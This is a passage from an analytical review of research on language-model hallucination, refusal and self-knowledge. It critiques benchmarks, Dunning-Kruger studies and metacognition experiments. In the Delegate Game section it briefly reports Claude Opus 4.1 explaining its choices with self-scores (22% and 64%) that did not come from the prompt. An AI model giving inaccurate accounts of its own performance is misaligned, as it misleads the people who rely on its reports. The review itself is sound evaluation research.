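| **Qwen 3 8B** | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| **Qwen 3 14B** | 3.4% | 8.2% |
| **Qwen 3 32B** | 5.9% | 22.4% |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 10.9% | 7.3% |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 9.4% | 25.7% |

The Qwen models fit the argument from expertise well up to 14 billion parameters. Both rates fall as the models grow, and the 14-billion-parameter model hallucinates about a third as often as the smallest one. But the largest model in each family does much worse than the second largest. Jung and Gonen conclude that a larger model isn't necessarily more reliable.

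The largest models do much worse than the smaller ones mainly in the column for questions that assume a made-up thing is real. When the question is whether the thing exists, Llama 3 70B is slightly better than Llama 3 8B, and Qwen 3 32B is only slightly worse than Qwen 3 14B. So it seems that extra knowledge hasn't made the largest models worse at recognizing that something is made up, and that they are probably just much less likely to decline to answer questions about it.

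Extra knowledge could still be part of the cause, because a model that has learned more about chemistry has more material for building a plausible definition of "entermolecule chemistry". The effect of knowledge is hard to separate from that of post-training, which developers may have done differently for models of different sizes. Jung and Gonen compared only two families above 14 billion parameters, and the newest models they tested date from 2025.

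### Whether specialist models are harder to fool in their own field

Developers sometimes train a general model further on medical or legal text to make a specialist. Jung and Gonen gave three specialists made-up terms from their own fields, along with the general models they correspond to. These are the average hallucination rates over the four kinds of question:

| Field | General model | Specialist model |
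|---|---|---|
| **Medicine** | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |
| **Medicine** | Mistral 7B: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
| **Law** | Mistral 7B: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |

MedGemma does what the argument from expertise predicts, and the other two specialists do the opposite. BioMistral and MedGemma are both medical models, so their field can't explain the difference between them. Gemma 3 4B also could improve a lot but could hardly get worse. Three specialists are too few to show which result is typical.

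Specialist training can also change how readily a model declines to answer. For instance, training on legal documents that always state an answer could make a model less likely to decline without teaching it any new terms. Jung and Gonen don't report how often the specialists decline questions about real terms, so their results can't separate this effect from a change in what the models know.

For these made-up terms, the rate of warranted refusals (*h*) is 9.9% for Gemma 3 4B and 52.8% for MedGemma. Suppose Gemma needlessly declined 1% of questions about real medical terms that it knew. If MedGemma needlessly declined 17%, the two models would have the same sensitivity (*d′*), and MedGemma's apparent improvement would come entirely from a greater readiness to decline. If MedGemma also needlessly declined only 1%, its sensitivity would be higher than Gemma's.

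The same reasoning could explain SaulLM's result. If Mistral needlessly declined 10% of questions about legal terms it knew and SaulLM only 1.4%, the two models would be equally good at telling real legal terms from made-up ones. SaulLM would just have a much higher threshold for declining.

Some of the made-up terms may also be unfair to a specialist model. For example, "levamisole dermatitis" never appears in the text the researchers searched, but levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a doctor could reasonably guess what the phrase means. A medical model that explained it without enough hedging would count as hallucinating, while a model that had never learned about levamisole might decline to answer and get credit for it. Knowledge can therefore raise the measured hallucination rate even when the model's answer is sensible.

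### Rare terms and made-up ones

Jung and Gonen tested eight general models on real terms and names. They called a concept common if it appeared at least 500 times in their collection of text and rare if it appeared no more than 15 times. They measured how often each model declined to make a comparison for each of four kinds of question and two sets of concepts, which gave them 64 rates.

Models that declined more often on made-up concepts also tended to decline more often on rare ones, with a correlation of 0.755. The correlation with common concepts was weaker, at 0.322. The rates for made-up concepts therefore account for about 57% of the variation on rare concepts but only 10% on common ones. Jung and Gonen conclude that researchers can use made-up concepts as a stand-in for rare ones, which are much harder to test on a large scale.

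That may be reasonable for predicting which models will decline most often, but a correlation doesn't show that the rates are similar. If every model declined exactly half as often on rare concepts as on made-up ones, the correlation would still be perfect. The 64 rates also come from only eight models, so a few cautious models could produce much of the correlation.

There is some sign of that general caution. The three models that most often declined to answer about made-up concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to decline more often about common ones. However, when a model declined to answer about a common concept, the reply often treated the concept as real but stated that it has no particular date or place, which may well be correct and is not an admission of ignorance.

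The important comparison for the argument from expertise is between rare concepts and made-up ones. Neither a novice nor an expert has heard of a made-up legal term such as "contempt bonis", but only the expert is likely to know an obscure real one. A specialist model could therefore answer more questions about rare terms without being easier to fool with made-up ones. Jung and Gonen's comparison doesn't test this, because it includes no specialist models and leaves out law, where none of the terms on their list was rare enough. It also measures only whether a model declined, so a wrong definition of a rare term counts the same as a right one.

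## Comparing fields and models: what the scores show and how they can mislead

Questions with real answers let testers score a model on how much it knows and on how often it invents an answer when it doesn't know, which is called its hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes both scores for dozens of models. If knowledge helped a model say when it doesn't know an answer, the models that know the most should also have the lowest hallucination rates.

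### Accuracy and hallucination in AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Each question has a short, exact answer that only an expert should know. The models can't search for answers, and they are prompted to say clearly when they don't know something, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

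If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of replies with those four grades, the scores are

accuracy = *c*/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*),

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

The index is zero for a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones. These are some of the results from the test's launch in November 2025. The index is calculated from the other two scores, except for Claude 4.1 Opus, where the hallucination rate is calculated instead:

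| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 (high reasoning effort)** | 39% | 81% | −10 |
| **Grok 4** | 39% | 64% | 0 |
| **Claude 4.1 Opus** | 36% | 49% | 4.8 |
| **Claude 4.5 Haiku** | 16% | 26% | −6 |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku, but when it didn't give a right answer, it was about three times as likely to give a wrong one instead of declining to answer. Among models whose size is public, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. PHANTOMBENCH found a similar pattern with made-up terms.

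Haiku made fewer errors than GPT-5 because it answered far fewer questions. When it did answer, it was no more reliable. Leaving out partly correct replies, 42% of its answers were right, compared with 44% of GPT-5's. Haiku's lower error count therefore doesn't by itself show that it is better at declining questions it would get wrong.

A model can lower its hallucination rate without any self-knowledge. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. Its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declines. If it declined half of the questions at random, it would get 20 right and 30 wrong, and its hallucination rate would fall to 37.5% (30 of the 80 questions it didn't get right). Its index would also improve, from −20 to −10. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they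 tested.

Haiku probably didn't decline questions at random. It was right on 42% of the questions it answered. If it would have got only 20% right by answering all of them, choosing which to answer roughly doubled its success rate, which takes self-knowledge. But its choices added nothing if it would have got 42% right either way. The published scores don't settle this because they don't include a round in which the model had to answer every question.

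The current version of the test gives better evidence that some models choose well when to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores can't be compared with those from the launch. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and an index of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies an accuracy of about 59%.

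By the same arithmetic, about 93% of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers were right, compared with 76% of Claude Fable 5.1's. If Gemini 4 Carbon had declined at random, it would have known the answers to about 93% of all the questions, which is unlikely, since no other model got more than 68% right. So it must have declined mostly questions it couldn't answer. But the most accurate model still has a much higher hallucination rate than a model that got fewer questions right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its index is not among the top three, so it probably answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

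The results by field don't show whether a model admits ignorance better in the fields it knows best. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A high index can come from knowing more or from declining to answer more often. Artificial Analysis also rescales the index within each field, from the worst model to the best, so readers can use its chart to compare two models in law but not to compare one model's results in law and health.

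### Similar knowledge, different admissions

A fairer comparison would use two models with the same amount of knowledge. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) report a pair that comes close. They picked subjects at random from Wikidata and asked 25 models to write roughly 200 words on each, including three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, place of birth and children. A program then checked whether the model had declined and, if not, whether its description resembled the subject's Wikipedia page.

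| Model | Described the right subject | Declined | Described something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 38.8% | 31.2% | 30.0% |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 38.8% | 2.5% | 58.7% |

The researchers take the equal shares in the first column to mean that the models have equally broad knowledge. On that reading, Llama admits ignorance for half of the subjects it doesn't recognize and Gemma for about 4%, and the difference would have nothing to do with how much they know.

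But the first column counts only descriptions that the models wrote. Llama declined 31.2% of the questions and may have known some of the subjects they asked about. If so, it knows more than Gemma and declined some questions needlessly. The automatic check also makes mistakes, since it agreed with human judges only 79% of the time.

In the second stage of the test, when a model had described the right subject, the researchers checked the three facts they had asked for and counted a missing fact as wrong. A model that described an actor correctly but said it didn't know where he was born would therefore get the same mark as one that invented a birthplace. The test gives a model credit for admitting it doesn't know a subject, but not for admitting it doesn't know a particular fact, and this problem matters more for well-known subjects.

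### Sensitivity and criterion

A fair comparison of admissions needs both sensitivity, measured by *d′*, and the criterion. The formula for the criterion is

criterion = −½ [*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)].

A higher criterion means that the model needs stronger signs of ignorance before it declines.

Take two models that each have the answers to 100 of 200 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Declines unknown questions (*h*)** | 69% | 50% |
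| **Declines known questions (*f*)** | 31% | 16% |
| ***d′*** | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **Criterion** | 0 | 0.50 |
| **Accuracy** | 34.5% | 42% |
| **Hallucination rate** | 24% | 43% |

The two models know the same facts and are equally good at recognizing what they don't know. But B declines less often, so it looks more knowledgeable and much less honest by the usual scores. A difference in how readily the models decline could explain some of the launch contrast between GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku.

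Needless refusals could also account for all of the difference between Llama and Gemma. Suppose Llama really knew 45% of the subjects and declined 13% of those, while Gemma declined only 0.3% of the subjects it knew. Both would then have a *d′* of about 1. These refusal rates are hypothetical, but the published results don't rule them out.

### Whether models overestimate themselves where they know least

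Researchers can ask a model to rate its confidence and compare the rating with its accuracy, instead of counting refusals. Two studies have done this to look for a Dunning-Kruger effect in language models, meaning a tendency to be most overconfident where they are least competent.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tests six models on 37 programming languages, with 90 to 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. The researchers measured confidence in two ways. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1 with every answer, and they asked which of two questions it was more confident about. They turned these pairwise choices into ratings, as chess federations do with game results, and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. They defined overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy.

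By both measures, the models were most overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, and better calibrated or underconfident in Python and JavaScript. Weaker models such as Mistral 7B were also more overconfident than GPT-4o.

However, the study's correlations don't support this conclusion. They use a different measure of overestimation, the stated confidence minus the pairwise rating. A Dunning-Kruger effect should make overestimation fall as accuracy rises, but this measure increases with accuracy (a correlation of 0.775). The study also reports identical correlations and p-values for the 37 languages and for the six models. A p-value of about 2 in 100 million is impossible for a rank correlation across six models, because six models can be ranked in only 720 ways.

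The pairwise ratings are also hard to compare with accuracy. A rating of 0.6 means that a question ranks fairly high among the others, not that the model expects to get 60% of such questions right. Subtracting accuracy from the rating therefore doesn't really measure overconfidence.

Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, gave four models 1,500 questions from each of four standard tests, or 24,000 trials in total. The tests cover academic subjects (MMLU), school science (ARC), common sense (HellaSwag) and trivia (TriviaQA). The models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

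| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 80.9% | 99.5% | 18.6 points | 0.01 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 75.4% | 86.0% | 10.6 points | 0.14 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 70.9% | 97.9% | 27.0 points | 0.18 |
| **Kimi K2** | 23.3% | 95.7% | 72.4 points | 0.10 |

Kimi K2 was by far the least accurate of the four models and the most overconfident, which Ghosh and Panday call compelling evidence of a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect. But Kimi K2 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, on the measure in the last column. That column shows whether a model was more confident when it was right, which is closer to self-knowledge.

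The result also depends almost entirely on Kimi K2, whose scores look wrong. It got 6.6% on HellaSwag, where guessing among the four options would get about 25%, so the scoring program probably misread many of its answers. A version of Kimi K2 had the second-highest accuracy of the 15 open models in KGHaluBench. Without Kimi K2, three models remain, and the middle one is the least overconfident.

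Some of the confidence figures that Ghosh and Panday report can't be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, average 99.5, so their standard deviation can't be above about 7, but the study reports 16.1. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it reports 41.0, when the maximum possible given its average rating is about 35. Ghosh and Panday take Haiku's large spread as a sign that it adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question, but some of that spread must come from errors in the data.

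### How overconfidence can rise without any change in self-knowledge

Even with perfect data, a model can appear more overconfident in fields where it is less accurate, although its self-assessment is equally good in every field. The simplest cause is that its confidence barely changes between fields. If its stated confidence is always 95%, its overconfidence is 95% minus its accuracy, which rises as accuracy falls.

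Gemini 2.5 Pro comes very close to this. Its average confidence stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% on all four tests, while its accuracy ranged from 92.0% on school science to 60.3% on trivia, so its overconfidence rose from 8 points to 40. This is a serious fault for anyone who relies on its trivia answers. But it doesn't show that the model is worse at judging its own answers on trivia, because its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on any test.

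The same problem arises in research on people. *Skill and self-knowledge*, a study of the Dunning-Kruger effect, found that less skilled people overestimated their scores more (a rank correlation of −0.43). But when the researchers separated the possible causes, differences in performance explained nearly all of this pattern, and differences in people's ability to judge themselves explained almost none of it.

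Chance errors in the accuracy score can also produce the link. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% in two fields and it states 70% confidence in both. On a test of 100 questions, it might score 55% in one field and 65% in the other by luck. It would then seem to be 15 points overconfident in its "weak" field and 5 points in its "strong" one. In symbols, if the measured accuracy is *A* = *a* + *e*, where *a* is the true accuracy and *e* is the error, then overconfidence is

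*C* − *A* = (*C* − *a*) − *e*,

where *C* is the average confidence. The same error raises one score and lowers the other. The usual remedy, which *Skill and self-knowledge* applied, is to measure skill on one set of questions and overconfidence on another.

The limits of the scale add to the problem. Someone who scores close to zero has almost no room to underestimate their score and a lot of room to overestimate it. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) include this as part of their explanation in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*. Psychologists still disagree about how much such artefacts explain. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness*, which looks for a similar effect in how people judge their own appearance, points out that some of Kruger and Dunning's original experiments and some later research count against a purely statistical explanation.

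Luck has little effect on the scores in Ghosh and Panday's study, because a score on 1,500 questions is usually within about 3 points of the true accuracy. It could matter more for a language like Ceylon, which had only 90 questions. But scoring mistakes can mislead in the same way, and a larger test doesn't remove them.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how well four models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Its first versions reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. Cacioli then checked his scoring program against human judgements and found that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed to find the right answer inside a longer sentence. After he corrected this, the most verbose model's measured accuracy rose by 13 points, and it fell from first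 place to third for informative confidence. The rank correlation between accuracy and informative confidence went from −1.00 to −0.80 on one set of questions and to zero on another.

Finally, a model may get different kinds of questions wrong in different fields. In a field it knows well, it mainly misses questions whose answers it almost knows. In a field it knows poorly, it also misses questions about people and places it has never come across, which are easier to recognize as unknown.

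Suppose a model declines 90% of questions about completely unfamiliar subjects and 20% of questions whose answers it almost knows. In Roman history, it can't answer 10 questions, all of the second kind, and it declines 2 of them, or 20%. In Byzantine history, it can't answer 70 questions, of which 50 are about unfamiliar subjects and 20 are ones it almost knows. It declines 45 of the first kind and 4 of the second, or 70% overall. The model seems far more aware of its limits in Byzantine history, which it knows less well, even though it treats each kind of question the same way in both fields.

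This would work against a Dunning-Kruger effect and could hide a benefit of knowledge. It is plausible because Cheang and colleagues found that errors drawing on real knowledge were much more common for popular subjects and much harder to detect. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) adds some evidence that gaps differ between fields. The study gave 30 open models quiz questions on 288 topics at three levels of difficulty. In topics where a model did badly overall, it did about equally badly at all three levels, whereas people in a small comparison got gradually worse as the questions got harder. A model's gaps in a weak topic therefore include many questions that people find easy. The study measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models would have declined those questions.

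Removing easy questions from a test could make the comparison between fields worse. If models already answer most of the software questions correctly, removing the easy ones will leave mainly near misses in software but a broader mix of questions in other fields.

### Allowing for skill at the task

A model that is good at a task also has an advantage in judging its own answers. Suppose a model must decide whether film reviews are positive or negative. If it is good at this, most reviews will seem clear to it, and it will make its few mistakes on borderline reviews, where its confidence is low. Its confidence will therefore separate right answers from wrong ones better than a weaker model's, even if both use the evidence each has equally well.

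Psychologists allow for this with a measure called meta-*d′*. They first calculate *d′* for the task itself, which here is how well the model separates positive from negative reviews. They then look only at the confidence ratings and calculate how large a *d′* an ideal judge would need to produce them. That number is meta-*d′*, and the ratio

meta-*d′*/*d′*

shows how much of the available evidence the model's confidence reflects. If a model has a task *d′* of 2 but its ratings are only as good as an ideal judge with a *d′* of 1.5 would give, the ratio is 0.75.

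*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model did three two-choice tasks at least 10,000 times each. It judged whether a passage was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the" from a sentence. After each answer it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models used much, but not all, of the evidence they had when rating their confidence.

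The researchers also calculated a more common measure, the probability that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Across the nine combinations of model and task, this probability was strongly correlated with skill at the task (rank correlation 0.9). For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, it differed significantly between tasks, while the ratio did not. On the common measure, these two models therefore appeared better at judging their own answers on some tasks than on others mostly because they were better at those tasks.

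The common measure is still useful to people using the model, because they need to know whether low confidence warns of a mistake. On these tasks, greater skill did make low confidence a better warning. But reading a sentence differs from recalling a fact, because a model can judge any review from the words in front of it, while a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has little evidence to weigh.

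### Self-knowledge by field

The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a model judges itself equally well in every field, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results so far as mixed. The survey's early evidence for differences between fields comes from Cacioli, who has since corrected it.

Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, calculated the ratio for one small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on 3,000 trivia questions in four fields. As a measure of confidence, he used the average log probability of the words in each answer, the quantity behind perplexity. He ran the model twice, once in its ordinary 16-bit form and once in a compressed form that stores each parameter less precisely. The last two columns give the more common measure, for which 50% is chance:

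| Field | Ratio, compressed | Ratio, 16-bit | Right above wrong, compressed | Right above wrong, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arts** | 0.61 | 1.54 | 71% | 68% |
| **History** | 0.62 | 0.47 | 67% | 67% |
| **Geography** | 1.21 | 0.80 | 63% | 67% |
| **Science** | 1.35 | 1.44 | 62% | 64% |

Arts was the model's worst field by the ratio in one format and its best in the other, though the questions and the model were the same. The simpler measure put the fields in the same order both times. The ratio's ranking changed partly because the ratio divides by *d′*. When *d′* is small, as it was here, a small change in it changes the ratio a lot.

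In the latest version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli argues against using the ratio for open-ended questions. The method needs a task with two possible answers, such as positive or negative, and a question like "Who painted this?" has no such pair. Researchers can treat "right" and "wrong" as the two answers, but then *d′* and meta-*d′* come from the same data and their ratio provides very little information.

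He replaces the ratio with a measure from information theory,

*I*(correct; confidence)/*H*(correct),

where *H* is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone sees the model's confidence, and *I* is how much the confidence reduces it. The result is 0 if confidence says nothing about correctness and 1 if it settles the matter. These are the values for four small models on trivia questions:

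| Field | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B (base) | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pop culture** | 0.345 | 0.331 | 0.303 | 0.275 |
| **Sports** | 0.350 | 0.269 | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| **Arts and literature** | 0.314 | 0.324 | 0.213 | 0.191 |
| **History and politics** | 0.244 | 0.297 | 0.192 | 0.143 |
| **Geography** | 0.241 | 0.284 | 0.184 | 0.084 |
| **Science and technology** | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.148 | 0.079 |

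All four models' confidence was least informative in science and technology, and for three of them it was most informative in pop culture. This shared pattern suggests that the differences come more from the fields, or the questions in each field, than from any one model's training.

Models' confidence doesn't seem to separate right from wrong answers best in the fields they know most about. In the 16-bit test, Llama 3 8B Instruct was least accurate in arts (65%), where its confidence separated them best, and more accurate in science (70%), where it separated them worst. Those differences are small enough to be chance. But Mosolova and Seddah found that open models generally do well on history, geography and mathematics and badly on celebrities, music and films, roughly the reverse of the order in Cacioli's table. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, so this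 is only suggestive. The pattern could arise if the models' errors in science are mostly near misses on things they partly know, while their errors in pop culture are mostly about people they know nothing about.

Models that knew more in general didn't clearly have more informative confidence either. Gemma 2 9B was the most accurate of the four models on trivia, at 63%, but its confidence was the least informative. The base version of Llama was the least accurate, at 48%, and its confidence was the most informative. On a second set of questions, the models ranked differently by how informative their confidence was, and accuracy didn't predict that ranking at all. These rankings could change again, because there are only four models and the corrected scoring program still misses some right answers.

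If a user accepted only the more confident half of each model's answers, accuracy would rise from 48% to 74% for the base version of Llama and from 63% to 80% for Gemma. Llama improves more, but Gemma's accepted answers are still more often right because its accuracy was higher to begin with.

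## Experiments that separate the limits of knowledge from awareness of them

Some questions look hard to anyone from their wording alone, such as one about the exact length of an obscure song. If a model declines that question but answers one about the capital of France, it may be responding to how hard each question looks rather than to what it knows.

This shortcut can look like excellent self-knowledge. Suppose a test has 50 hard-looking questions, of which the model can answer 10, and 50 easy-looking ones, of which it can answer 40. If the model declines all the hard-looking questions and none of the others, it declines 40 of the 50 it can't answer (*h* = 80%) and 10 of the 50 it can (*f* = 20%). Its *d′* is 1.68, higher than that of any fine-tuned model described earlier. Yet within each group, it declines the questions it can answer as often as the ones it can't, so it has no sensitivity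 in either group.

*d′* corrects for how readily a model declines to answer, but not for how hard the questions look. Researchers have tried several ways to correct for this too, but most solve only part of the problem.

### Finding out what the model holds

A tester first needs to know which facts the model has, and a wrong answer doesn't prove that a fact is missing. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) put each question to a model six times, with three worked examples in the prompt. In one attempt the model always chose its most probable word, and in the other five its choices were slightly random. The researchers counted the model as having a fact if all six answers were right and as lacking it if all six were wrong, and they set aside the rest.

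They then changed the prompt for the facts that the model held. The mildest change was an instruction to be factual, with one worked example instead of three. Under this prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, which had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, named the Arctic fox instead. Across two question sets, three models got 4–12% of held facts wrong. The harshest change put three wrongly answered questions before the real one, and the error rate rose to 11–24%. This test is a bit unfair, because a text that begins with three wrong answers may well continue with a fourth.

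When the researchers added a line asking for factual answers "regardless of any issues in the text", the models corrected 9–51% of their errors on facts they knew but only 1–3% of their errors on facts they did not know. If the models had said they did not know the answer, they would have avoided a false answer in both cases, but the admission would have been true only for the facts they lacked.

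Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, checked the labels in another way. They steered each model by shifting its internal activity towards the pattern typical of its correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13–21% of the errors on held facts and 5–7% of the errors on missing ones. Steering can't supply a fact that the model never learned, so the difference is good evidence that the labels at least partly reflect what the models know. The smaller figure suggests that the models did have some of the "missing" facts, though a few of the corrections could be lucky guesses.

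The sampling method probably explains some of those mistakes. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.5. This setting squares each word's probability before rescaling. Suppose a model gives a one-word right answer a probability of 30% and a wrong one 70%. At this temperature, it produces the right answer only 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or 16%, of the time. It has about a 43% chance of getting all five random attempts wrong, and the sixth will certainly be wrong because it uses the most probable word. The method can therefore easily label a fact as missing when the model partly knows it.

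Ignoring this distinction seems to cause only a modest error in most studies of admissions. According to *HACK*, Llama 3.1 8B held 66% of the facts in TriviaQA and lacked 31%. If it gets 5.3% of the held facts wrong under the mild prompt, about one in ten of its errors is on a held fact. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the same calculation gives about one in twenty.

These errors matter more when the model is confident. Simhi and colleagues measured confidence in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first word, and set the threshold for "confident" where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Models made between 9% and 43% of their errors on facts they held with confidence above this threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

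Some errors will be above any such cut-off just because right and wrong answers overlap in confidence. So the researchers checked whether different everyday prompts led to confident errors on the same questions. On Natural Questions, using first-word probability, 26–41% of the questions with confident errors under at least one of two prompts had them under both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was 5–14%, so the confident errors are not just noise. A confidence threshold won't catch them, nor will it catch the errors that Cheang and colleagues traced to real knowledge of a subject.

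Testing which facts a model holds gives the labels needed to calculate *h* and *f*. It doesn't show whether the model can distinguish the facts it holds from those it lacks, or whether it does so based on the question.

### Letting the model pass a question to a teammate

Researchers can't ask a monkey how sure it is, so they let it skip trials and record when it does. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted this method for language models, partly because a model trained on a great deal of human writing about doubt can reproduce that language whether or not it is uncertain.

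In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, trying to get as many right as possible for the team. The prompt begins with 50 earlier questions and an invented record of which ones the teammate got right, from which the model has to work out how good the teammate is. Ackerman tested 17 models on 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 factual questions from SimpleQA, using a multiple-choice and a short-answer version of each set. He had already asked each model the same questions on its own, so he could check whether it passed the ones it had got wrong to the teammate.

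To control for question difficulty, he calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together after removing what other variables can explain. These variables were the subject, the type of answer, the length of the question, the share of characters that aren't letters and, for the science questions, people's ratings of their difficulty. For models that report their probabilities, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

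Many models still tended to pass on questions that they had got wrong, but the link was weak. The highest partial correlation was 0.3, which means that being right or wrong earlier explained about 9% of the remaining variation in a model's choices. Whether an answer was right is a crude guide to confidence, since a model can be right by luck. So Ackerman also used entropy,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

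where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to option *i* when it answered alone. It is zero when the model is certain and highest when it favours no option. The partial correlation with entropy reached nearly 0.5 in the best model.

Surface cues often influenced the choice at least as much as this signal did, and the models used them badly. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted passing pointed the wrong way. For instance, several models passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with its teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone. It gained 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

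Newer and more capable models generally showed more self-knowledge in this game, which fits the idea that knowledge helps. But they also had newer post-training, and some of the differences between models look like habits that post-training might have taught. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering for themselves, while Grok 3 leaned towards passing. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices by citing its score on the earlier questions, which it gave as 22% in one explanation and 64% in others. Neither figure came from the prompt.

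The game seems to measure self-knowledge better than a direct question does. When Ackerman asked models how confident they were, their ratings followed the surface cues more closely, and entropy mostly less closely, than their choices in the game did. Models' choices in a simpler game, where they could skip a question and lost a point for a wrong answer, also depended more on how hard people would find the question.

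The main weakness is that Ackerman's controls cover only the cues he thought of. If a model relied on any other sign that a question was hard, that would count as self-knowledge. His best control, the estimate for college-educated people, reflects what is hard for people rather than for language models. A model might have learned that language models do badly at a certain kind of question, and so pass such questions on without checking whether it has the answer. Ackerman acknowledges this possibility but thinks it unlikely to explain everything, because models from many developers succeeded on obscure facts that nobody would have trained them to expect.

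### Telling the model that its answer was wrong

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate which answer it would give. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. It is told that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asked for a different one. A model that can work out its earlier answer will avoid repeating it.

Models also change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman ran a second version in which the prompt said only that the answer had been lost in transmission. If *c* is the share of answers that change in the game and *c₀* the share that change in the neutral version, the score is

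(*c* − *c₀*)/(1 − *c₀*).

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game scores 0.5, which is about the highest score any model got. A model that picked one of four options at random would change its answer 75% of the time, and every model changed its answers less often than that.

A model could also change its answers by guessing, by picking an option it finds implausible, or by becoming more random overall. Ackerman tested each of these explanations using the probabilities available for some of the models. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers more often on both sets of questions in ways that none of these explanations could account for. They usually switched to what had been their second choice.

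The Second Chance Game avoids this problem better than the Delegate Game does, because a model can't work out which wrong answer it gave from the difficulty of the question. But it tests a different ability, since a model could know exactly what it would say about Adam Kalai's birthday without knowing that the date was wrong. Grok 3 shows how much the two abilities can differ in practice. When it passed a question to its teammate in the Delegate Game, it sometimes added what it would have answered, and this often matched its earlier answer. Yet on the short-answer questions in the Second Chance Game, it did not change its answers more often than in the neutral version.

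### Asking "do you know the answer?" separately

A more direct method is to ask the model a question and also ask whether it knows the answer. The order matters because a model that answers first can inspect its answer before judging whether it knows. *AwarenessBench*, by Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), has the model answer first and then asks, in the same conversation, whether it thinks it knows how to solve the problem. The score is the share of questions on which the model's claim matches whether its answer was correct, so a model that gets 20% of the questions right can score 80% by always saying "no".

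Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They put the two questions in separate conversations and calculate *d′* from the replies. They also train models on TriviaQA questions to make the replies match.

Their method, called ESMA, makes many copies of a model, adds a little random noise to the parameters of each, and scores the copies on pairs of questions. A copy gets 2 points for a right answer that it claims to know, 1 for a right answer that it claims not to know, 1 for a wrong answer that it claims not to know, and 0 for a wrong answer that it claims to know. The researchers then move the original model's parameters towards the noise that did well:

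*θ* ← *θ* + (*α*/*N*) Σ *Fᵢ εᵢ*,

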